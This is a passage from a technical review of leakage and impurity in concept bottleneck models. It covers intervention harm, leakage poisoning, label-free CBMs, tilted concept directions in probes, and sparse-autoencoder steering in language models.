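Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) turn the second complaint into a definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They call a model interpretable to a person if both reach the same result from the same inputs. In a concept model, the relevant inputs are the concepts, so once somebody knows them, the rest of the photograph should add no information about the answer. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree, since a model can meet this condition for some inputs and not others.

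### Corrections that lower accuracy

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether impurity harms interventions, using dSprites, a dataset of white shapes, with five independent concepts. They trained one CBM that passed on probabilities and another that passed on logits. The two had similar concept and task accuracy, but the logit model had considerably higher impurity scores. When the researchers replaced randomly chosen concepts with their true values, the probability model's task accuracy rose and the logit model's fell.

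The correction method might explain this difference, because it sets probabilities to 0 or 1 but logits to percentiles of their training values. The researchers therefore compared two logit models corrected in the same way. The encoders had the same capacity, but one label predictor had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and the other had layers of 8 and 4. Concept accuracy was similar, and the model with the larger predictor was about 4% more accurate on the task. Corrections helped that model and harmed the other, which also had higher impurity scores.

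This rules out the method of correction as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that impurity is the cause. A very small label predictor may respond badly to unfamiliar concept values even if the concepts are pure. The correlations described earlier, between leakage scores and responses to intervention on eight datasets, make it more likely that leakage contributes.

### Why an accurate model may need to leak

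Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, arguing that a model with an incomplete concept set needs it to be accurate. Most real concept sets are incomplete because labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a task will require. Espinosa Zarlenga also assumes, citing user studies, that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability.

The proposed solution is to control where the extra information goes. Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept representation into a concept part, which a correction overwrites, and a residual, which it leaves alone. The leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

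- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals R contain everything about the task label Y that the photograph X reveals and the concept labels C do not.
- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Here C̄ᵢ is the concept part for concept i, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The concept part must add as much information about the task to the rest of the model's representation as the true label adds to the other labels.

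A model with one unit for wing colour and a separate, unlabelled unit for the crest would meet both conditions. The wing unit that signals a crest fails the first condition, because correcting it erases that signal. If the unlabelled unit also contained a copy of the wing colour, the model would fail the second, because the label predictor could use the copy and correcting the wing unit might not change the predicted label.

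To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to the training objective. It is the task loss after every predicted concept has its true value. With cross-entropy and the best possible label predictor, this loss equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change the first term, so lowering the loss increases the information in the residual, which is what sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a corrected representation already separates into true concepts and a residual, so it doesn't show that training will produce localisation.

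Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training, the true wing colour is always available in the same unit, so learning to use it there should be easier than learning to encode it again elsewhere. In one test, an ordinary network learned to name birds with the intervention loss on 22 of its units but no concept loss. Those units came to predict their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's answers.

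This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that responding well to corrections is weak evidence about what a unit represents. Ordinary concept models on the same data had a mean concept AUC of about 0.94.

### A leaky model that accepts corrections

The main experiments used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. Several leaky designs responded to corrections about as well as an independently trained CBM, or better. These included concept embedding models and a hybrid CBM that added only a few unlabelled units to the labelled ones. These results show that leakage does not necessarily make interventions fail.

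With the incomplete set of attributes, corrections had little effect on other leaky models or made them worse. These models included a jointly trained logit CBM, a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled units, and a concept embedding model trained without random corrections. With the full set of 112 attributes, corrections helped all of these models, though less than they helped the independent CBM. Adding the intervention loss made the models respond to corrections on the incomplete set too, and increased the concept embedding model's training time by only 10%.

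Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the independent CBM with the hybrid CBM, which was trained with the intervention loss. The last column of the table gives the number of each species' five largest weights that the model shared with an independent CBM.

| Model | Species accuracy | Mean concept AUC | Shared top-five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM with intervention loss | 73.3% | 0.937 | 4.31 |
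| Independent CBM | 47.6% | 0.939 | 4.45 (two training runs compared) |

Without the intervention loss, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 of the five. The agreement is notable because the hybrid model had 522 units to choose from and the independent model had 22. Models whose extra information survives a correction showed the same benefit on four other tasks.

However, on the most incomplete of these tasks, with 9 of 85 animal attributes, jointly trained CBMs that pass on a single probability per concept lost accuracy when corrected. The intervention loss had made them more accurate than independent CBMs before any correction, but the corrections overwrote the leaked information. Leakage can therefore coexist with useful corrections if the leaked information is kept separate from the units being corrected.

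The bird comparison is good evidence for combining a side channel with the right training, but it doesn't show that impurity in the concept units themselves is harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in unlabelled units as leakage, whereas purity concerns the representation of each labelled concept. The hybrid model's 22 concept units could be fairly pure while the other 500 units carried the information the labels lacked.

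### Can users still follow the decision?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable unless critics say how they would measure it. The hybrid model looked no less interpretable than the independent one by the usual measures. But we can't tell from these measures whether interpretability was lost, because the earlier experiments showed that concept AUC reveals little about leakage.

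The weights are more informative, but comparing only the largest ones has two weaknesses. A weight's influence depends on how much its unit varies. If a wing unit ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 3, it can change a species score by at most 3. An unlabelled unit that ranges from 0 to 50 can change the score by 5 with a weight of only 0.1. Many small weights can also add up to a large effect.

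The hybrid model identified birds with accuracy 26 percentage points higher than the independent model, although almost all of its largest weights were on the same concepts. Most of that gain must come from information outside the 22 labels, so a user who looked only at the top five weights would miss much of what determined the answers.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept set is incomplete. This reply conflates explaining the correct label with explaining the model's prediction. Even if incomplete concepts can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, they can explain why a hard CBM gave its answer, because its label predictor receives only the concept values. A user could see which concepts led to the answer even when it was wrong.

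By Barbiero and colleagues' definition, the hard model therefore has an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. A direct test would give people the concept values and ask them to predict the model's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments instead simulate the user by copying in the true labels. They support the more modest claim that a partial explanation can be useful. Many users may prefer a partly explained model that is right 73% of the time to a fully explained one that is right 48% of the time.

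### Harmful corrections despite benign leakage

Four months after that defence appeared, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that its two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. They define intervention harm as the average task loss after a correction minus the average task loss before it. A positive value means that giving the model true information made its predictions worse on average.

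They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof uses a small artificial task. Suppose, in bird terms, that black wings and crests are independent and each occurs in half of the birds. The task is to predict a number Y, which is the sum of 1 if the bird has black wings and 10 if it has a crest, so a bird with both has Y = 11. Only the wings have labels, and the model gets them wrong for 1% of birds.

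The residual is 0 if the *predicted* wing value and the crest value are equal, and 1 if they differ. The label predictor combines the residual with the predicted wing value to recover the crest. This works even when the wing prediction is wrong, because the residual depends on the same wrong prediction. It fails when someone corrects the wing value, because the residual still depends on the original prediction. The table shows this for a crested bird without black wings that the model has mistaken for black-winged.

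| | Wing value | Residual | Inferred crest value | Predicted Y | True Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| After correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The user fixed the wing value, but the residual stayed the same, so the label predictor now infers that there is no crest. The squared error for this bird rises from 1 to 100. Averaged over all birds, it rises from 0.01 to 1.

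Both conditions nevertheless hold as the theorem requires. The predicted wing value adds one bit of information about Y to the residual, as much as the true wing label provides. Given the true wing label, the residual lacks only 0.08 bits of the one bit needed to determine the crest. This gap shrinks towards zero if the encoder makes fewer mistakes, while the harm grows if the crest counts for more than 10.

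In general, for an error rate p and a crest worth b, the average squared error rises from p to b²p. The harm is unlimited only because the range of Y is unlimited. The variance of Y is (1 + b²)/4, so the error after the correction is less than a fraction 4p of that variance, and about 4% of it in the example. The model gives the exact answer for the same 99% of birds before and after the correction, but its errors on the other 1% grow. So the theorem proves that the two conditions can't rule out harm, but it doesn't prove that nearly benign leakage will cause a large loss of accuracy in a classifier.

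The intervention loss would also discourage this particular code. When all concepts are corrected, a residual that recorded the crest would reduce the loss to zero, while the constructed residual leaves it at about 1. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to the definition of benign leakage than to training with the intervention loss.

The harm arises when a concept changes and the residual does not. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by extending the joint bell curve of the stochastic CBM to the residual units, so correcting a concept also shifts the residual scores according to their covariance with it. This covariance depends on the photograph. That matters for the example above, where the residual should follow the wing value in birds without a crest and do the opposite in birds with one. A single covariance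 for all birds would be zero and leave the residual unchanged.

Marcou and colleagues also use the intervention loss. They report that their model had better task accuracy than competing models on incomplete concept sets, and that corrections remained effective. They evaluated interventions by correcting a given share of concepts at random and measuring the average accuracy, which can rise even if some sequences of corrections do harm.

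### Correcting only some of the concepts

The intervention loss applies to a model in which every concept is correct. A user with 112 attributes to check will probably correct only a few, and the loss does not directly constrain how the model behaves in that case. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish full harm, which occurs after all concepts are corrected, from partial harm, which occurs after only some are.

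Correcting only some concepts can do harm even without leakage. If a user corrects the wing colour but leaves a wrong value for a related attribute, the label predictor may receive a combination that never occurred in training. Leakage is another source of unfamiliar combinations, because a corrected concept may no longer fit the residual.

Verghese and colleagues propose a monotonic loss to reduce partial harm. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then correct one more. If the last correction raises the task loss for an example, the increase becomes a penalty; otherwise the penalty is zero. The penalty can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so the model can't lower the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

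The first test of the two losses used artificial data with five labelled concepts and between two and fifteen unlabelled ones. Five concepts can be corrected in 120 different orders, and the test covered all of them. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The intervention loss removed full harm on average but not partial harm, and adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Full harm and the share of harmful orders were greater when the task depended more on unlabelled concepts.

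The bird-photograph experiment trained hybrid CBMs with 32 unlabelled units on each of 80 different sets of 50 attributes, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The intervention loss changed full harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019 nats, so correcting every concept no longer made predictions worse on average. But 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful intermediate state, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054 nats. Adding the monotonic loss reduced these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004 nats. Species accuracy was about 78% with or without the extra losses.

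The harm was smaller than the percentages suggest. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 nats at any intermediate step. An increase of 0.0054 nats multiplies the probability of the correct species by about 0.995 on average across the test birds, though a correction could still have reduced it severely for a few of them.

Corrections also helped very little. With the intervention loss alone, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the loss by 0.0019 nats, which multiplies the probability of the correct species by about 1.002. The concept predictions still had room to improve, with a mean squared error of 0.156, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. The label predictor may have relied mostly on the unlabelled units, so that correcting the concepts had little effect, good or bad. Another possible reason is that the corrections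 used the noisy labels of individual photographs, not the majority labels for each species that Koh and colleagues used.

The monotonic loss could make this problem worse. It would not penalise a model that ignored its concepts, so the other terms of the objective have to keep the model responsive. A low harm score is therefore a good sign only if corrections also improve the model's predictions. The loss also penalises some reasonable responses, because it applies to each example separately. For instance, learning that a bird has white wings should make "crow" less likely, even if the bird turns out to be an albino crow.

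The losses slightly reduced concept accuracy. Mean squared error was 0.141 with neither loss, 0.156 with the intervention loss alone and 0.146 with both. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that they corrected concepts at random, whereas real users would choose which ones to check, and that some partly corrected states may be implausible.

### Shifted images and shortcuts

A residual that helps on familiar photographs can hurt accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to the bird photographs and then corrected the concepts. An ordinary CBM eventually reached the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones. A concept embedding model did much worse on the noisy images, even with every concept corrected.

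The difference arises because a correction in an ordinary CBM sets the unit to a fixed value, so once every concept has been corrected, nothing from the noisy image reaches the label predictor. In a concept embedding model, the vector that a correction selects still comes from the noisy image. The researchers call the resulting damage leakage poisoning. They propose that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as an ideal predictor given only the corrected concepts.

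This creates a trade-off, because the information that makes up for missing concepts on clean images also remains after a correction on noisy ones. The researchers' model, MixCEM, represents each concept with a fixed vector plus a residual computed from the image. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy in bits of the predicted concept probability. The model keeps 92% of the residual at a probability of 0.99 and none of it at 0.5. The researchers report better accuracy than strong baselines on both familiar and shifted images. This safeguard depends on the model being less certain about unfamiliar images, so a residual could still mislead a model that is confidently wrong.

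Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shifted data can make corrections less effective and that leakage can help a model learn shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside, arguing that all neural networks are prone to them and that research on robustness already deals with them.

That separation doesn't fully hold for concept models. In the 2023 experiment with misleading grey backgrounds, leakage let the model pass background information through the bottleneck and use it as a shortcut. Shortcuts are a general problem, but a pure bottleneck would have blocked this one. Verghese and colleagues also suggest that if a true concept value makes a prediction worse, the label predictor may have learned to rely on a pattern that includes the encoder's mistakes.

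### Leakage between concepts

The arguments for tolerating leakage apply mainly to task leakage. Barbiero and colleagues consider task leakage useful when the concept set is incomplete and the leakage is well controlled. But they argue that leakage between concepts is always undesirable because it always harms alignment, the match between the model's concepts and the user's. Unlike the missing crest, bill colour already has its own unit, so there seems to be no need for the wing unit to encode it too.

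Impurity can help when a photograph leaves a concept uncertain. In the example where the bird's wings are hidden, the bill is the best available evidence of their colour, so a user who wants the best estimate benefits from a model that uses the bill to predict it.

The same impurity can mislead a user who treats the wing and bill scores as two independent pieces of evidence, because the bill then counts twice. It can also leave the wing score wrong after a user corrects the bill. Suppose the model mistakes a pale bill for a black one and gives black wings a probability of 0.8. Correcting the bill should lower that probability to 0.2, but an ordinary CBM leaves it at 0.8. Models that pass corrections on to related concepts, such as the stochastic CBM, can update it.

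## Does the same hold for machine-written labels, linear probes and language models?

Most of the experiments so far used image models trained on labels from people. Such labels are expensive, and many networks are too large to retrain with a concept bottleneck. Researchers therefore also get concept labels from other models, or use labels to find concepts inside an already trained network.

### Scores from a vision-language model

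A label-free CBM replaces human concept labels with a model's scores. A language model lists concepts that might help to recognise each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which converts images and phrases into vectors that can be compared, then scores how well each image matches each concept. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), a linear concept layer on top of a frozen image network learns to reproduce these scores. The layer's outputs are rescaled to a common spread, and a sparse linear predictor, in which most weights are zero, uses them to predict the class. The outputs are continuous, and no yes-or-no label constrains them.

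*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests what information such outputs carry. Seokhun Park, who also designed the latent class model, retrained several models after randomly reassigning the concept labels among the training images. The shuffled labels kept their frequencies and their correlations with each other but were unrelated to the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts can then only guess, which gives 1% accuracy on photographs from 100 classes.

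| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| Latent class CBM | 1.0% |

With the correct scores, the label-free model reached 64.8%, so it lost no accuracy when its concepts became meaningless. This is probably because each of its 892 concept outputs is a weighted sum of the image network's features, whatever the target scores were. Rescaling magnifies even tiny differences between images, and with enough such sums the label predictor can recover the features. A hard model can't pass on the features this way, because the best it can do with shuffled labels is to predict each concept's overall frequency for every image, and a yes-or-no value drawn from that frequency contains no information about the image.

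Park had an interest in the outcome, but the latent class model did no better than the plain hard CBM. Park also had to switch off the label-free method's filter to run the test, because it would have rejected every shuffled concept. The 65.3% therefore shows how much the architecture can pass on without meaningful concepts, not how much an ordinary label-free model leaks.

The other models in the table also learned from machine-written labels, since CLIP had produced their yes-or-no values. Machine labelling alone therefore doesn't explain the leakage, which comes from the continuous outputs and linear layers.

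Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, reached a similar conclusion by algebra. If f(x) is the vector of image features, a linear concept layer computes W₁f(x), and a linear label predictor computes W₂W₁f(x). Since W₂W₁ is a single matrix, the whole model is an ordinary linear classifier. If the concept layer has at least as many independent outputs as there are features, the two layers can reproduce any linear classifier, apart from the effect of the sparsity penalty. Models of this kind classified photographs into 100 classes with over 85% accuracy when their "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

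Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear concept layer. This prevents the two matrices from merging, but it doesn't limit what each output can contain.

Park also corrected concepts one by one, in random order. On photographs from ten classes, correcting 50 of the 143 concepts raised the hard CBM's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free model's from 86.7% to 77.8%. The correction method may explain part of that drop. A label-free model's concept outputs aren't "yes" or "no" values, so Park replaced them with the average output for training images with the same label, and the label predictor had never been trained on inputs containing so many averages.

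### Machine labels compared with expert labels

Even a pure representation of a machine-written label is useful only if the label means what people take it to mean. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared CBMs trained on expert labels with several trained on the output of vision-language models, using the same list of concepts for all of them.

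The most direct comparison is between two CBMs that differ mainly in their labels. One learned from expert labels, and the other from labels produced by LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that answered a yes-or-no question about every concept in every training image. In the table below, precision is the share of LLaVA's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the concepts present that it found.

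| Dataset | LLaVA's precision and recall | OIS, expert labels | OIS, LLaVA labels | Leakage, expert labels | Leakage, LLaVA labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn 3D scenes | 13%, 13% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Celebrity faces | 69%, 67% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Bird photographs | 92%, 66% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Debole and colleagues calculated the oracle impurity score (OIS) from the importance of each output in a fitted model instead of from AUCs, so these values aren't comparable with earlier ones. For the leakage score, they sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the task label. They then trained one linear classifier on the first few predicted concepts and another on the true labels of the same concepts, and repeated this, adding more concepts each time. The score is the average amount by which the first classifier outperforms the second, with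 negative differences counted as zero and the result scaled to a maximum of 1.

Expert labels gave the lowest OIS on all three datasets, including against three other designs that used vision-language models. But OIS also counts inaccuracy, so wrong labels raise it even without leakage.

Expert labels do not consistently give lower leakage scores, and low scores can be misleading. On the drawn scenes, the model with LLaVA labels hardly learned the task, so its concept outputs had little task information to leak. On the birds, the true attributes already identify the species, so the predicted attributes can offer little advantage in predicting it. The label-free CBM had a leakage score of only 0.01 on the birds, and its species predictions were almost as good as those of the expert-trained model (an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.69). Yet its concept outputs corresponded poorly to the expert labels.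 The leakage score did not show that the model could identify birds without representing the named attributes.

The score of 0.99 on the faces, where the task was to predict a celebrity's gender, suggests that outside information can also enter through the labels. If LLaVA's answer about lipstick depends partly on whether the person looks like a woman, the label contains information about gender. A network that copied such labels exactly would be pure when measured against them but impure when measured against a person's labels. This explanation is a guess, but lipstick and goatees were among the most entangled concepts in that model. People's bird labels, set by majority vote within a species, have a similar fault.

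Better annotators can close much of the gap. Grounding DINO, a model that locates phrases in images, labelled the birds with 97% precision and 90% recall. A CBM trained with its labels had an OIS of 0.10, compared with 0.09 with expert labels. Debole and colleagues chose fairly small annotators and expected larger ones to do better. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends using human labels, where they exist, for specialised subjects such as medicine, because the method works best on subjects that CLIP handles well. Espinosa Zarlenga infers that even perfect annotation would leave the concept list incomplete, because label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

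### How correlation tilts a concept direction

Concept labels can also locate a concept in a network that was not trained on them. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activations of one layer. Its weights define a direction in activation space, called a concept activation vector. A simpler method subtracts the average activation for images without the concept from the average for images with it.

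Correlation between concepts brings such directions closer together. In the running example, half of the birds have black wings, and 80% of those birds have black bills, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose a layer represents both concepts perfectly with two units. The first is 1 for black wings and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for black bills and 0 otherwise. The true wing direction is then (1, 0), at right angles to the true bill direction, (0, 1).

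The black-winged birds have an average activation of (1, 0.8), and the others average (0, 0.2). The difference is

(1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6),

which is 31 degrees away from the true wing direction. The same calculation for bills gives (0.6, 1). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For these two it is 0.88, although the network keeps the concepts completely apart.

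We read the wing concept by multiplying each activation by the direction. Birds with neither feature score 0, those with only a black bill 0.6, those with only black wings 1, and those with both 1.6. Every black-winged bird scores higher than every other bird, so the reading has a perfect AUC for wings. But because the four scores are all different, we can also tell from a bird's score whether its bill is black, so the reading is impure even though the network isn't.

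A linear classifier would avoid this tilt here because the wing unit alone separates the birds, but with noise in the activations it tilts too. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best least-squares probe for wings is 20 degrees off, and the angle approaches 31 degrees as the noise grows. The bill helps the probe predict the wings when the wing unit is unclear, just as it helped the encoder when the wing was out of view.

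High probe accuracy therefore doesn't confirm that the direction is right. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Probing the Probes* from tests on image networks. They recommend judging probes by their alignment with the concept instead of their accuracy.

### Measurements of tilted directions

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) varied the correlation between concepts directly by training a network on each of three versions of a dataset of drawings of coloured, patterned shapes. When every combination of colour, pattern and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, their vectors were almost as similar as two vectors trained separately for the same concept.

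Vectors for different colours tended to point in opposite directions, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues treat this as entanglement, but it does not necessarily make the vector impure, because an object correctly labelled "red" is also not blue or green. The vector would be impure if it also separated blue objects from green ones.

They then tested an explanation method that depends on these vectors. The method counts how many images of a class would get a higher class score after a small step in the concept's direction. For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on data in which only triangles were red appeared to be sensitive to red, although the class depends only on stripes and shape. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the tilted vector because the network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly.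 But the network could have treated red as evidence for a triangle without making mistakes, because every red object in those data was a triangle. The apparent sensitivity to red could therefore come from a tilted vector or from a network that relies on the correlation.

Tilted directions can also cause unintended changes when researchers use them to edit a network's output. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, added the "necktie" direction to the internal code of an image generator trained on celebrity faces. The generated faces gained neckties, but some also gained moustaches or glasses.

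### Attempts to separate the directions

In the two-unit example, several methods recover the true directions. One method compares only birds that share the other concept. Among birds with pale bills, the black-winged ones average (1, 0) and the rest average (0, 0), so the difference, (1, 0), is the true direction for black wings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) recommends a version of this method that takes all the examples for a probe from one class. Another method estimates the effects of all the concepts at once by regression. It uses the birds whose wings and bills differ in colour to separate the effects, but it requires a label for every concept on every image.

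Erogullari and colleagues instead penalise concept directions that are not perpendicular to each other. This made the directions almost exactly perpendicular and lowered the average AUC only slightly, though AUC rose for some concepts and fell for others. The adjusted necktie direction added neckties without also adding moustaches. In a second test, they taught a network to associate date stamps with blond hair by stamping a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They often added a white box to the stamped photographs too. Suppressing the original "timestamp" direction helped slightly on stamped photographs but greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones. Suppressing the perpendicular version worked well on both.

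Perpendicular directions are the right target only if the network represents the concepts at right angles. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) tested the effects of changing the directions and the representation separately. They used a frozen vision-language model and 256 concepts labelled by a multimodal language model. Small added networks (adapters) converted the vision-language model's image vectors into new ones. To test whether the concepts combine cleanly, the study added up ten concept readings for each image and checked whether the intended image ranked among the top five of 278. Overlap in the table is the root mean square of the cosine similarities between all pairs of directions.

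| How they obtained the directions | Overlap | Intended image in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between averages | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Joint regression, then made perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| Joint regression, adapters trained to reduce overlap | 0.057 | 72.8% |
| Joint regression, adapters trained on this retrieval task | 0.104 | 82.2% |

Regression removed about a third of the overlap but hardly improved retrieval. Making the directions exactly perpendicular afterwards helped less than changing the representation, and the method with the best retrieval had nearly twice the overlap of the fourth method. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor guide to how well the concepts separate.

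The fourth method was, however, worse at reading a single concept, with an average AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.907 for differences between averages. Zhou and Gerych expected this, because the simpler directions can use correlated concepts as extra evidence. They note that regression controls only for concepts on the list, so an unlabelled concept can still skew a direction.

Theory gives another reason not to equate angles with purity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the probe directions for two different features can be almost parallel. The direction that represents a feature can also be nearly perpendicular to the one used to read it. Limits on the lengths of the vectors rule out both cases. Perpendicular directions can also be impure. If the wing unit itself had encoded the colour of the bill, rotating the bill direction would not have removed that information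 from the wing unit.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

The same tilt can occur in language models. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) gives the example of a probe for whether a sentence is true. If truth correlates with another feature in the probe's training sentences, the probe can miss the direction that represents truth.

Some language models have a concept bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds neurons that learn to detect labelled concepts in a prompt and that users can adjust to steer the generated text. The neurons' accuracy at detecting concepts was within one percentage point of that of a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned for the task. But without an additional adversarial part of the training, adjusting them controlled the text little better than chance, so accurate detection was not enough for control. We would expect this if the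 model also represented the concept elsewhere and relied on that copy, as a CBM with a side channel can.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) says that leakage is a known obstacle to interpretation and control, and that independent training makes leakage impossible. That second claim is too strong, because the predicted concept values can still contain extra information, as they apparently did in the independent model for knee x-rays.

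### Probes compared with features learned without labels

For language models, the main alternative to concept labels is the sparse autoencoder. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and learns to rebuild the activations from that list. Each number is a feature, and researchers look for its meaning after training. They hope each feature will correspond to one concept.

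Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared supervised probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area and could control how strongly concepts were correlated, for instance by making positive sentences about science more common.

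Mueller and colleagues first confirmed that each probe predicted its own concept accurately and the others only at chance level, which is the informal purity test for independent concepts. They then measured how strongly each concept correlated with its probe or with the single best autoencoder feature. Probes did better than autoencoders until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. The probes' performance was stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. One autoencoder, which learned from the differences between pairs of sentences, was stable even at a correlation of 1, as its theory predicts. Mueller and colleagues write that earlier comparisons, which tested one concept at a time, also tended to favour simple supervised methods.

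According to DCI, most of the autoencoders' unlabelled features responded to only one concept, so their lower scores don't mean that the features mixed concepts. Each concept was spread over many features, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. However, DCI is weak evidence of purity, as the earlier hand-made test showed.

A steering test gave less favourable results. Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for a concept to five times its highest value in the training data, then used probes on the last layer to measure how much each concept changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in all the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three types of autoencoder, both models and two levels of correlation. The test covered 11 concept values, such as "past tense" and "science", so at 0.25 each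 unrelated value changed roughly half as much as the intended one. When the researchers steered two features together, the effects added up, so interactions between features did not cause the low selectivity.

Poor selectivity does not prove that a feature is impure. Purity concerns what a concept's representation contains, whereas selectivity, like the localisation condition for benign leakage, concerns the effect of changing it. Later layers may connect concepts that were separate earlier, and steering a feature at five times its highest normal value is a severe disturbance. The reported selectivity scores also cover only autoencoders, so they don't show whether supervised directions would steer more selectively.

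The next table compares these tests with OIS on two properties that matter for purity.

| Test | Allows for naturally correlated concepts? | Detects extra information that the model doesn't use? |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | Yes, through the true labels | Yes, if a small network can decode it |
| Accuracy with shuffled concepts | Shuffling removes the link between concepts and images | No |
| Leakage score of Debole and colleagues | Yes, through the true labels | Only about the task, and only if a linear classifier can decode it |
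| Angle between directions | Only if joint regression produced the directions | No, it measures geometry and not information |
| DCI | No | Often not, if the concept has a clearer location elsewhere |
| Steering selectivity | No | No |
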